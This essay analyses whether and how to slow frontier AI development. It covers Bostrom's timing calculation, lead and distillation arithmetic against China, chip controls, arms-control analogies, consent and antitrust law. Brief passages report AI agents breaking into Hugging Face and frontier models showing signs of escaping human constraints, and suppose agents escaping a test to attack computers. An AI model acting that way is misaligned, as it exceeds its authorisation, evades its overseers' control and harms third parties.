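The most obvious objection is that Bostrom leaves out future generations. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds this especially odd because Bostrom's earlier work helped persuade people to care about the far future. He also doubts that Bostrom's calculation reflects what living people want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of being killed in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He thinks that a solid majority of the world's people should consent before anyone takes such a gamble, and complains that Bostrom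 doesn't mention consent.

In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that a count of healthy years leaves out other things people want, such as happy lives for their children. Another commenter imagined everyone becoming infertile but otherwise living happily until they died. Most politicians would call that a catastrophe, but it would barely change the result of Bostrom's calculation. The same commenter argued that earlier generations, reasoning this way, would have risked everything for a slim chance of immortality. If ten generations in a row had each accepted a 20 percent chance of extinction, humanity would have had only about an 11 percent chance of surviving them all.

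Bostrom replied that he doesn't consider the focus on living people the correct moral view, only a possible part of a more complicated one. Another reader defended that focus by pointing to falling birth rates and to how little people sacrifice for distant descendants. That is some evidence that most people care more about their parents and children than about people in the year 3000. But people could care much less about future generations and still object strongly to there being none.

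Bostrom also writes that his paper doesn't by itself support any particular policy. It is most convincing against the view that any noticeable risk of extinction justifies waiting indefinitely. It is a much weaker argument against waiting a year or two, which is often the best choice in his own model even when future generations count for nothing.

### Stopping is different from slowing

In the worked example, a permanent halt would lead to 6 million lives being lost every year. If companies instead worked at four-fifths of their usual speed for five years, they would end up one year behind, and 6 million lives would be lost in total. A one-year pause would lead to about the same loss if everyone restarted at full speed. wolajacy's argument about investors is a reason to prefer the slowdown to the pause, because companies that keep improving their models are less likely to frighten investors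 away.

Bostrom also worries that a temporary halt could become permanent. The people in charge might always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, and their successors might decide the same. For this reason, he finds it relatively attractive for the leading company to pause alone and use up its lead. Such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up, though Bostrom notes that this lead is only a few months.

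Katja Grace, who has surveyed thousands of AI researchers about the risks, thinks people worry too much that AI development would never restart after a pause. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) compares them to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames for fear of never getting warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people are unlikely to forget about it. This is a good answer to wolajacy, because later investors would have the same reasons as today's investors to want superintelligence.

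Grace also calls the stakes of too much regulation "minuscule" compared with those of too little. That is hard to accept without numbers. In the example, an unnecessary ten-year halt would lead to 60 million more deaths, which is as bad as adding 0.7 percentage points to the chance of extinction. Someone could reasonably risk such a halt if they think AI is 10 percent likely to kill everyone, but not if they think it is 0.1 percent likely.

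### Who loses from a delay?

People close to death would lose the most by waiting. Suppose that superintelligence would cure everyone immediately if launched today, but has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. A patient with a 20 percent chance of dying within a year has a 90 percent chance of being cured if the launch is today, but at most an 80 percent chance if it is a year from now, even if the delay removes all the danger. A healthy 20-year-old has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying that year, and would benefit from waiting if the delay lowers the risk by even 0.1 percentage points. In reality, treatments would take time to arrive, so many of the sickest people would die before receiving them, with or without a delay.

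Poor people also have more reason to want AI developed quickly. Jones observes that extra consumption is worth more to them, so they should be more willing to gamble for much higher living standards. Bostrom adds that they tend to die sooner, and that giving priority to the worst off would therefore favor an earlier launch. Both arguments assume that the benefits reach poor people reasonably quickly. Someone in a poor country might wait many years for an expensive new treatment but would share the risk of extinction from the first day.

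Some people think the young should have priority because the old have already had a full life. Bostrom replies that old age seems less worth prolonging mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might relieve. Even now, many old people value their remaining time highly. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

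These conflicts also arise within families. A grandmother may prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they may want an earlier one to save her. Bostrom thinks such wishes roughly cancel out. If so, young and old still disagree, and a government that chooses a pace will favor one group over the other.

### What existing models could do in the meantime

A slowdown at the frontier doesn't stop people from using the models that already exist. In the worked example, if those models could deliver two-thirds of the year's medical benefit, the delay would lead to 2 million deaths instead of 6 million, and the break-even point would fall to about 0.02 percentage points. The benefits could even come sooner in some areas, because a company that trains fewer new models has more computing power left for hospitals and researchers.

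Waiting is most likely to do little harm where the main obstacle isn't the models' intelligence. Bostrom doubts that systems just short of general intelligence would quickly lower death rates, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then more time to reach patients around the world. Stronger models would face many of the same obstacles. While those obstacles remained, doctors could keep testing the drugs that today's models had helped to find, and patients would lose little from a slowdown.

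Some benefits may need much stronger AI. Nobody has shown that existing models can stop people from aging, and the 1,400-year lives in Bostrom's calculation depend on that or something close to it. People who hope for such a breakthrough would lose more from a slowdown than those who mainly want better cancer drugs.

If weaker or more specialized models made people live much longer, the case for waiting would be stronger, because fewer people would die during the delay. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, superintelligence is five years away and starts with a 50 percent chance of killing everyone. The best pause once it exists is 1.3 years at normal death rates, but 6.3 years if medicine has made everyone as likely to survive each year as a healthy 20-year-old.

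## Would China or other rivals take the lead?

The calculations of what people would lose by waiting are based on the assumption that the delay might make people somewhat safer. If the United States slows down and China does not, Americans could bear those losses and be no safer.

Treasury Secretary Bessent, who calls himself one of the key people behind US AI policy, often makes this objection. 观察者网's *美财长大放厥词* (2026) reports that in a June speech in New York, he ranked the risk of China pulling ahead above both safety problems and job losses. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November he described America's lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that people already use in cyberattacks. David Sacks argues that a slowdown would let adversaries unconcerned about safety catch up. The News International's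 *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026) reports that President Trump, asked in September whether he would support slowing AI, answered, "Whoever wins AI wins."

The objection makes one claim about safety and another about power. The first is that a Chinese laboratory would build a dangerous system even if American companies slowed down. The second is that China's government would then have the strongest AI. One claim can be true without the other. For example, if a Chinese company built the dangerous system a year later than an American one would have, the slowdown would have delayed the danger by a year even though the United States lost its lead.

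Amodei accepts much of the objection. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes him agreeing with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. Amodei expects projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party to run the alignment risks that US companies are trying to prevent. Even if they avoided those risks, he thinks they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. But unlike Bessent, he concludes that democracies can slow down, as long as they don't slow by more than their companies' lead.

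He gives too little evidence for his assumption that Chinese companies would be less careful. American agents broke into Hugging Face, and the Chinese company Moonshot gave up some of its model's hacking ability for safety.

### How much time a lead can buy

A lead is the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present level of capability. Suppose the leader is *L* months ahead and both move at the same speed. The leader then drops to a fraction *r* of its former speed, while the follower carries on as before. Each month the follower closes the gap by 1 − *r* months, so it catches up after

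*L / (1 − r)* months.

With a lead of 8 months and half speed, that is 16 months. Other speeds give these results:

| Leader's new speed | Follower catches up after | Delay to the frontier by then |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80 months | 8 months |
| 75% | 32 months | 8 months |
| 50% | 16 months | 8 months |
| 25% | 11 months | 8 months |
| Complete stop | 8 months | 8 months |

The delay is 8 months in every row. At half speed, for example, the leader makes 8 months' worth of progress in 16 months, so it ends up 8 months behind where it would have been. A leader acting alone can therefore delay the frontier by at most the length of its lead, and its speed determines only how quickly it uses up that lead. If it wanted to stay at least 3 months ahead, it could delay the frontier by only 5 months.

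The formula assumes that the follower makes progress independently, but real followers copy the leader. One method is distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Chinese rivals are closing the gap quickly by distilling American models without permission. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* adds that most advances in either country soon spread to the other.

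Suppose half of the follower's progress comes from copying, and that half slows in step with the leader. When the leader drops to half speed, the follower drops to three-quarters. It now gains only a quarter of a month each month and needs 32 months to catch up instead of 16. The frontier arrives 16 months late instead of 8. If *s* is the share of progress that comes from copying, the follower catches up after

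*L / ((1 − r)(1 − s))* months.

A follower that only copied would never catch up. But if the leader slowed down, the follower might not slow right away. A company 8 months behind would still have 8 months of its rival's work to learn from, so it could keep up its speed until it ran short of things to copy. Spies could also end the lead immediately by stealing the leader's newest model.

### How far behind are Chinese and open-weight models?

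American companies are only a few months ahead of Chinese ones in research, according to *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), which Forethought published in October. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, which is consistent with this because both open-weight models in that comparison are Chinese. The estimate is only a rough guide to the gap between the countries, since hacking is one skill among many and companies on both sides have unreleased models.

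The open-weight gap also matters for rivals other than China, because a government with no AI industry of its own can run a published model.

If American companies with a four-to-seven-month lead dropped to half speed, they would delay the frontier by the same amount before Chinese companies caught up. If half of Chinese progress came from copying, the delay would be 8 to 14 months. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, so he needs either a longer lead or for China to slow down too, and he is asking for both. In May his company, Anthropic, published *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, which set a goal of a 12-to-24-month lead.

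The United States is much further ahead in computing power. Parrack estimates its advantage at about nine to one. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*, Anthropic's May paper cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, reaches 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

Parrack thinks this advantage gives the United States room to slow down. One leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. The lab could then drop to about 53 percent of its full speed and still match the Chinese lab's pace. Even if Chinese models were as good as American ones, China would not be as powerful, because the United States could run far more AI systems. If China put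 half its computing power into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much computing power left as China for other uses, including defense.

But the UK institute found that the gap between American and Chinese labs in hacking had narrowed. If American labs really do research almost twice as fast, Chinese labs should be falling further behind. Anthropic attributes the narrowing to Chinese labs distilling American models, smuggling chips and renting computing power abroad. Chinese researchers may also be good at doing more with fewer chips.

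The case for slowing down depends heavily on how Chinese labs stay close to the American frontier. If they mainly copy, a slower frontier would slow them too, but if they rely on their own ideas, they would keep their speed and soon overtake American labs.

Parrack also argues that careful work may lose less time than it seems to. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A slower company could also have accidents, though, so it might not avoid such delays. The argument about spies is stronger, because American labs are not on course to protect their models from a foreign government's hackers, and extra time would help them do so. Until they do, China could steal any lead they gain by racing.

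### Chip controls

Restricting China's access to chips is one way to lengthen the lead. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that Amodei asked Washington in a September essay not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. He also wanted a crackdown on smuggling and on Chinese companies' use of data centers abroad.

The US government has acted on the last of these. Chinese labs had been able to use Nvidia's chips in overseas data centers without importing any. Under a rule that took effect on November 19, companies need a license for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Nvidia's H200 is still the most advanced chip that China can buy under license. Bessent says that Chinese companies have ordered few H200s because they want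 to build up their own chip industry, which he thinks is "probably many years behind".

The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the wait between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to overseas chips. If Moonshot then made progress half as fast, an American company could also slow to half speed without losing ground to it. But less frequent releases may each be a bigger improvement. Moonshot may also keep some of its access, since the rule requires licenses rather than banning the service.

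Chip controls could make an agreement with China either easier or harder to reach. Bessent said in June that China was willing to discuss AI only because the United States was ahead. If he is right, a longer lead gives American negotiators more to bargain with. But the new rule took effect the day Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed the chip curbs among the threats to a fragile détente. The controls also give China another reason to make its own chips, which would eventually make the controls less effective.

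### What the Chinese side has said

China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", treating a company executive's proposal much like US policy. The state-run Global Times interviewed three Chinese researchers, who were also critical. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, complained that Amodei admits he will eventually need China's cooperation but wants to hold China back until then. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-weight models.

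Xiang has a point, because to Beijing, Amodei's plan looks as if the United States would make China slow down before inviting it to discuss a slowdown. Amodei could reply that without a lead, democracies couldn't safely slow down first.

Fudan University's analysts had been just as skeptical of Anthropic's proposal in June, writing that "no state is inclined to voluntarily restrict its capabilities". They also cited a report that six Anthropic engineers were helping the US National Security Agency use Mythos and design offensive cyber operations. That report would give a Chinese official reason to doubt that the company was proposing a pause for everyone's benefit.

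Chinese leaders do say that AI is dangerous. At the Shenzhen meeting, Xi called for the two countries to work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). On November 3, 凤凰网 reported that China's economic planning agency would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life cycle of AI systems.

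An essay that month in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further. According to *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a research center in Washington, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. In September Berkowitz had written that nobody in China was having the same kind of "we'd-better-stop moment" as the American companies. The Qiushi essay suggests that at least some people close to the leadership now share the companies' fear.

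China's leaders may still not want to slow down. The planned standards for AI's whole life cycle could cover training as well as release, and companies might need more time to meet them. But a government can also write standards so that its companies can move fast without accidents. The essay's appearance in a party journal shows that the leadership is willing to see its ideas in print, but not that it has decided to act on them. Neither the essay nor the planned standards requires any Chinese company to delay training a model.

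The US and China have agreed on some modest steps. In September Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, though the summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Bessent said in November that the two countries also expected to share good practice in testing models before release. After the Shenzhen meeting, he announced that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military action that uses AI.

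An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If a swarm of American agents escaped from a test and attacked Chinese computers, the US government could quickly explain that it hadn't ordered the attack. But neither government would learn through the channel what the other's companies were training. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

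All this is weak evidence for Bessent's claim that "the Chinese won't pause", because the US government hasn't proposed a pause for China to refuse. Trump was reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Shenzhen he opposed global rules that might stifle AI. A Chinese official could just as fairly say that China can't pause because the Americans won't.

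Xi's calls for cooperation are weak evidence too, since he risks little by making them while the United States rejects global rules. It would be more convincing if a Chinese company postponed a frontier model for safety reasons, or if Chinese officials agreed to let foreigners inspect a data center.

### Ahead in what, and for how long?

Bauschard, who teaches debate, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he thinks people who warn of a Chinese lead rarely explain what China would lead in. The United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while China has AI in more factories, cars and hospitals. A country also needs minerals, energy, factories and engineers to build a fleet of AI-driven drones. ARI's *The Weakest Link* finds that China is strong in energy, data and talent, although the United States is ahead in chips.

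On this view, a lead matters when it lets one side do something the other can't counter. If China could break into American weapons systems and American defenders couldn't detect it, China would have a serious advantage, whichever country had the top-ranked chatbot. Governments could therefore slow frontier AI development in general and still keep up in the few areas where falling behind would be dangerous, such as cyber defense.

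People who believe in the race would reply that AI is unlike other technologies because AI that can do research can improve every other technology. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, predicts that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. If AI also speeds up its own development, a lead of a few months could become very large. Their argument therefore depends heavily on recursive self-improvement, which is also what people who want a slowdown fear most.

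Bauschard argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control but treating the same systems as obedient tools of governments when he writes about China. If AI becomes powerful enough to make factories and armies unimportant, it isn't obvious that Washington would still control it. The criticism is only partly fair to Amodei, who says that Chinese projects might lose control of their AI as well as use it for conquest. It applies better to anyone who wants to win the race but doesn't explain how the winner would keep control of its AI.

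Talking about AI development as a race may also make the rivalry worse. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine, on how China might react if it believed American companies were close to human-level AI. Its leaders might attack Taiwan or sabotage American AI projects before the advantage became permanent. Anthropic wants a long lead to give safety researchers more time, but China could see that lead as a reason to act soon. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* criticizes the belief in Washington that the United States can "lock in" its lead. If that belief is wrong, American officials could frighten China by pursuing a permanent lead they can't achieve.

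What officials say can affect how urgent the rivalry between the United States and China seems, though the two countries would still be rivals if politicians stopped talking about a race. If Chinese leaders could see that American companies had slowed down, they would have less reason to fear a sudden American breakthrough.

### How far the arms control comparison goes

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists, in order of difficulty, several possible agreements with China that Amodei described in September. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require both countries to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would set a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. Amodei compares this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but let each side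 keep enough to deter an attack.

The comparison holds in one important respect, because each country is safer if the other holds back. The United States would also keep its lead if both countries agreed to slow down equally. At half speed, an American lead of 8 months would become 16 months, because China would need twice as long to do the same work. This answers Bessent's objection, but only if both sides keep to the agreement.

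Checking that countries were slowing AI development would be harder than checking missile limits was, as Anthropic concedes. Inspectors could count missiles, but a developer can speed up AI progress with a better algorithm, which may leave nothing for a satellite to photograph. Fudan University's analysts add that Cold War treaties covered fairly stable technologies, whereas AI models could go through several generations while diplomats were still negotiating. Some of the work is also secret. In May the Pentagon agreed with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to run their AI on classified military networks. The US government would be reluctant to show those networks to Chinese inspectors.

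Few startups or university laboratories have enough chips to train a frontier model, so an agreement that covered the largest developers would cover most of the danger for now. The analysts' argument that thousands of these smaller groups would escape any agreement is therefore weaker.

Secret violations of an AI agreement would also do more damage than violations of missile treaties did. A country that hid a few extra warheads still couldn't prevent its rival from retaliating, but an AI project that secretly exceeded a limit on the pace of development could use each improvement to speed up the next.

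Even without that feedback, the two countries would need different levels of assurance. Suppose the United States led by 8 months of full-speed work, both countries agreed to work at half speed, and China secretly worked at full speed. China would need 16 months to catch up, so if inspectors found the violation within six months, the United States would still be at least 5 months ahead. If the United States cheated for the same six months, its lead would grow to 11 months. China would therefore have more reason than the United States to insist on quick and thorough inspections, which American companies and the Pentagon would find hardest to accept.

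## Who should decide the pace, and do the companies calling for restraint gain from it?

If the United States and China agreed on a pace for AI, they would set it for the whole world, although almost four-fifths of the world's people live in neither country. Without an agreement, the heads of a few companies largely decide the pace, and everyone else has even less say.

Some people argue that, however well the companies behave, anyone who exposes others to a serious danger needs either those people's agreement or a fair public procedure in which they have a say. A surgeon who operates without asking wrongs the patient, even if the surgeon was certain the operation would help and it succeeds. If frontier AI is similar, a company that takes a 10 percent chance of killing everyone wrongs billions of people even if they all survive and end up richer.

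This argument is about who decides, so it doesn't directly support going slower. A public with a fair say could choose to speed up. Polls suggest Americans would rather slow down, but people in poor countries, who have more to gain from growth, might disagree.

### How much risk needs consent?

One objection is that every technology puts people at risk without their consent. If a driver needed the consent of every pedestrian, nobody could drive. Even the philosopher Robert Nozick, who believed in unusually strong individual rights, doubted in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a theory of rights could provide a principled threshold below which one person may impose a risk on another.

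In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk, starts from a right not to be put at risk by others. He allows an exception if the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. Driving can pass this test because drivers endanger one another and even people who don't drive get deliveries and ambulances.

Frontier AI might pass the part of Hansson's test about benefits if it leads to cures that reach most people. It does worse on fairness, because a farmer who owns no shares in an AI company would run the same risk of extinction as its founders but imposes no comparable risk on them. The test also suggests an alternative to delay, since a government could make the system fairer by taxing AI profits and sharing them widely.

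The comparison with cars also depends on the size of the risk. Road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year, or 12 million in a decade. A 0.1 percent chance that AI kills everyone within a decade amounts to 8.2 million expected deaths, while Hubinger's 10 percent amounts to 820 million, almost 70 times the road toll. Someone who accepts the lower figure can reasonably compare AI to cars, but even then, nobody could correct the rules after an extinction, as legislators can change speed limits after seeing the accident figures. The objection is a good reply to people who want unanimous consent, but those speed limits are also an example of the public controlling a risky technology.

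A slowdown also imposes losses on people who haven't agreed to it, such as patients waiting for a cure. Nozick thought that people who stop someone from doing something merely risky may owe that person compensation. His example was an epileptic forbidden to drive. He didn't extend this to someone who plays Russian roulette on unwilling people, or to a manufacturer that uses an unusually dangerous process. An AI company would presumably compare itself to the driver, and its critics would compare it to the manufacturer. The patients have a stronger claim to compensation than either, because they aren't endangering anyone.

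### Do customers consent by buying?

Hundreds of millions of people use frontier AI, and by choosing it they can accept risks to themselves, such as bad advice from a chatbot, but not risks to their neighbors. Hugging Face, for example, bought nothing from OpenAI that would explain the break-in. Felstead (2026) observes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the catastrophic risks fall largely on people who aren't parties to any transaction.

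Refusing to buy doesn't protect anyone from those risks either. Someone who cancels a subscription because of the risk of extinction still faces it. In 1748 David Hume answered a similar claim, that people consent to their government by not leaving the country. He compared them to a man carried onto a ship in his sleep who can leave only by jumping into the sea.

### Can governments do better?

A public procedure needs a government to run it, and governments may decide badly. Officials who set the pace could favor a friendly company, or withhold a model from the public while their own spies use it. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June showed how quickly a government can take a product away from everyone. Kapoor and Narayanan also reasonably fear that licensing would permanently expand the state's power over research.

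Voters can remove a government and courts can overrule it, but outsiders have no comparable way to remove the head of an AI company. These checks help only the citizens of democracies, though, and Americans are about 4 percent of the world's people. A fair procedure can also produce a foolish decision. Someone who cares only about the outcome might therefore prefer a careful company to a reckless government, while someone who takes consent seriously would think the public was just lucky that the company had good judgment.

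### Karpf's case against leaving it to Amodei

An AI company leader's sincere warning can be a reason for someone else to decide the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) believes Amodei is sincere and agrees with him that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning that competition. It was preparing to sell shares and reportedly planned to tell investors that its potential market was worth more than $30 trillion. Karpf writes that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public." He concludes that the industry can't be trusted to restrain itself, and that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic.

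In a newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf adds that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned". That is too strong, because a company that loses customers or pays damages after an accident has a selfish reason to be careful. Moral concerns and self-interest conflict mainly when the harm falls on people who can't make the company pay, but those cases matter most here.

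Karpf also exaggerates when he describes Amodei as wanting the industry to regulate itself. Amodei asks governments to require embedded evaluators at other frontier companies, and in June he wanted the government to be able to block dangerous AI, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). OpenAI has asked for public oversight too. According to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), it published a blueprint for federal rules on June 2, the same week Altman met congressional leaders.

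All three men therefore want some government control, but Karpf worries about who will design it. He complains that Amodei wants the law to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Such a law would add little work for Anthropic but a lot for a rival that had done none. Karpf would rather the government use the powers it already has. He cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), who says the agency could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies responsible for harm.

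Karpf is especially doubtful about evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill. Bank supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator at Anthropic might sit next to people with similar skills and much higher pay. He has seen the company advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and an evaluator on a fifth of that would be tempted to apply for one. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed.

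The temptation is real, but it is a reason to pay evaluators well and give them legal powers, which is compatible with most of what Amodei has proposed. They disagree more about what to do before a law exists. Volunteers could find out what kind of access works, which would help legislators decide what to require, but they could also make the industry look so well supervised that legislators see no need to act.

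### How a slowdown could pay the leaders

The leading AI company can gain from an industry-wide slowdown even if AI is perfectly safe. Suppose it is three months ahead and earns an extra $1 billion for every month that it has the best model. If every company drops to half speed, the closest rival needs six months to match that model instead of three, and the leader earns $6 billion from its lead rather than $3 billion. The leader also saves money by training new models less often. Customers lose because they wait longer for better models. The leader may still prefer to go fast, since better models bring in new customers.

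Not every way of slowing AI has this effect:

| Rule | Leading companies | Newcomers | Open-weight developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone works at half speed | Keep their lead for twice as long | Need twice as long to catch up | Need twice as long to catch up |
| Nobody may exceed a fixed level of capability | Stop at the limit and lose their lead | Can catch up | Can catch up |
| Every model must pass a $50 million test | Can easily pay | May have to give up | May have to give up |
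| Only frontier models must pass the test | Pay for it | Pay nothing until they reach the frontier | Pay nothing until they reach the frontier |
| Developers must be able to withdraw a model | Can comply | Can comply if they run the model themselves | Can't comply once people have downloaded it |

Safety rules can lead to regulatory capture even if nobody designs them for that purpose, because they can burden small companies more than large ones. A $50 million test would take 0.1 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion a year, but all the revenue of one that earns $50 million. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* suggests that expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could keep smaller competitors from catching up, especially Chinese ones such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which both publish open-weight models.

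Amodei says the answer "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of." Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic tries very hard to make proposals that "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies". Lawfare confirms that he has repeatedly asked for fewer hurdles for smaller companies that aren't at the frontier. The table supports him to the extent that his rules apply only to frontier companies. His proposed chip controls may be good policy, but they can't count as a sacrifice, because they hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors and place little burden on Anthropic.

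A slowdown could also concentrate political power. Inspectors can check five companies more easily than fifty, so a government that wants to enforce a limit has a reason to keep the number of developers small. It would then depend on those few companies for expertise and for its own AI. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that something like this has already happened, because as governments and charities took an interest in extreme risks, the government's ties to technology companies grew stronger. But racing can concentrate power too. If recursive self-improvement turned a lead of a few months into a huge one, a single company could gain more power than any group of regulated companies would have.

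EconoTimes lists other possible motives. A voluntary slowdown might prevent stricter laws, such as the ban on superintelligence that Bernie Sanders has proposed. It would let companies earn back what they have spent on existing models. It might also give them a respectable excuse if their progress was stalling. The last motive fits the facts badly, because four days before Amodei's September essay, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

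### What the companies have done

Anthropic had already drawn suspicion by reportedly filing for a listing just before its June proposal. On November 19 it sold about $81 billion of shares at $83 each, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). Warnings about AI's power may have helped the sale by making the product sound important. But investors pay for growth, and a company that wants to slow down promises less of it, at least in the short run. The timing is suspicious, but it is weak evidence about whether Anthropic gains from calling for restraint.

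On November 30, eleven days after the new shareholders had paid, Anthropic announced that it was postponing its latest training run. Announcing the delay in early November would have risked a lower price for its shares, and so would have been slightly better evidence that the company puts safety first. But the reasons for the delay may have arisen only later that month.

OpenAI delayed its own listing in September, and a Guardian report linked by EconoTimes connected the delay to concerns about AI safety. Delaying a share sale can cost a company far more than signing a statement. But companies also delay listings because they expect a better price later, and Karpf describes Anthropic as beating OpenAI at its own game that summer.

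What a company lobbies for can be better evidence of its position than what its executives write. According to Axios, Alex Bores accused OpenAI of lobbying against compulsory audits in states including Massachusetts. He complained that technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists "to do the very opposite". OpenAI said it was working on safeguards that governments don't yet require, but that doesn't address whether it lobbied against audits. Bores campaigns for AI regulation and has his own reasons to embarrass the company. But lobbying, unlike a private motive, has witnesses and often leaves records, so reporters can check his claims.

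The companies have also acted against their own interests. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, and OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold. Amodei's defense of existing liability laws leaves Anthropic open to lawsuits. These decisions are hard to explain if the companies' concern is only for show, although the companies chose how much to give up and for how long.

### When a motive counts as evidence

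OpenAI and Anthropic may gain if people accept their case for restraint, but people can check that case without trusting either company. They can see that AI agents broke into Hugging Face. They can also judge for themselves the argument that competing companies will take too many risks, because its soundness doesn't depend on who makes it.

Motives matter when people have to take someone's word. Suppose you think there is a 50 percent chance that a slowdown is necessary. A company with nothing to gain would call for one 80 percent of the time if it was necessary and 20 percent of the time if it wasn't, so its call should raise your estimate to 80 percent. A company that would profit from a slowdown might call for one 80 percent of the time in either case, so its call should leave your estimate at 50 percent. People often mistakenly lower their estimate when they discover a motive. If a slowdown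 would be so expensive for a company that it would call for one 40 percent of the time when it was necessary and only 2 percent of the time when it wasn't, its call should raise your estimate to about 95 percent.

The hardest claims to check are about unreleased models and how much AI is speeding up research inside the companies. The companies' motive is a good reason to discount these claims until outsiders confirm them, and to read any rule a company drafts with particular care. A company can be right that AI is dangerous and still propose the version of the rule that suits it best.

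### Why rivals may not be allowed to slow down together

Another reason to be careful when competitors agree to hold back is that they may be forming a cartel. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". As Felstead explains, courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms (the "rule of reason"). But they treat some agreements as illegal *per se*, meaning that they don't consider the justification. An agreement between competitors to limit output is a standard example, so a city's biggest bakers couldn't defend an agreement to bake less bread by arguing that people eat too much of it.

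A joint pause looks like such an agreement, because competitors would be promising not to develop or sell certain products. How dangerous this is legally depends on the details. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, who study AI governance, have proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer should pause and notify the others, who would then pause work on similar models until the danger had been dealt with. Felstead compares several versions:

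- If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk.
- If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the companies have a better defense than if they had signed with each other. But one company's failure still stops another's work.
- If the companies sign a formal agreement with one another, a court might find it illegal *per se*.

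Firm commitments, inspections and penalties would make companies more likely to keep to a pause, but they would also make it easier for a plaintiff's lawyer to prove that an agreement exists.

Courts might not accept safety as a defense even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this defense "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls on outsiders. Even so, a company's lawyers could reasonably advise against spending years in court to test that defense.

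### The subscribers' suit

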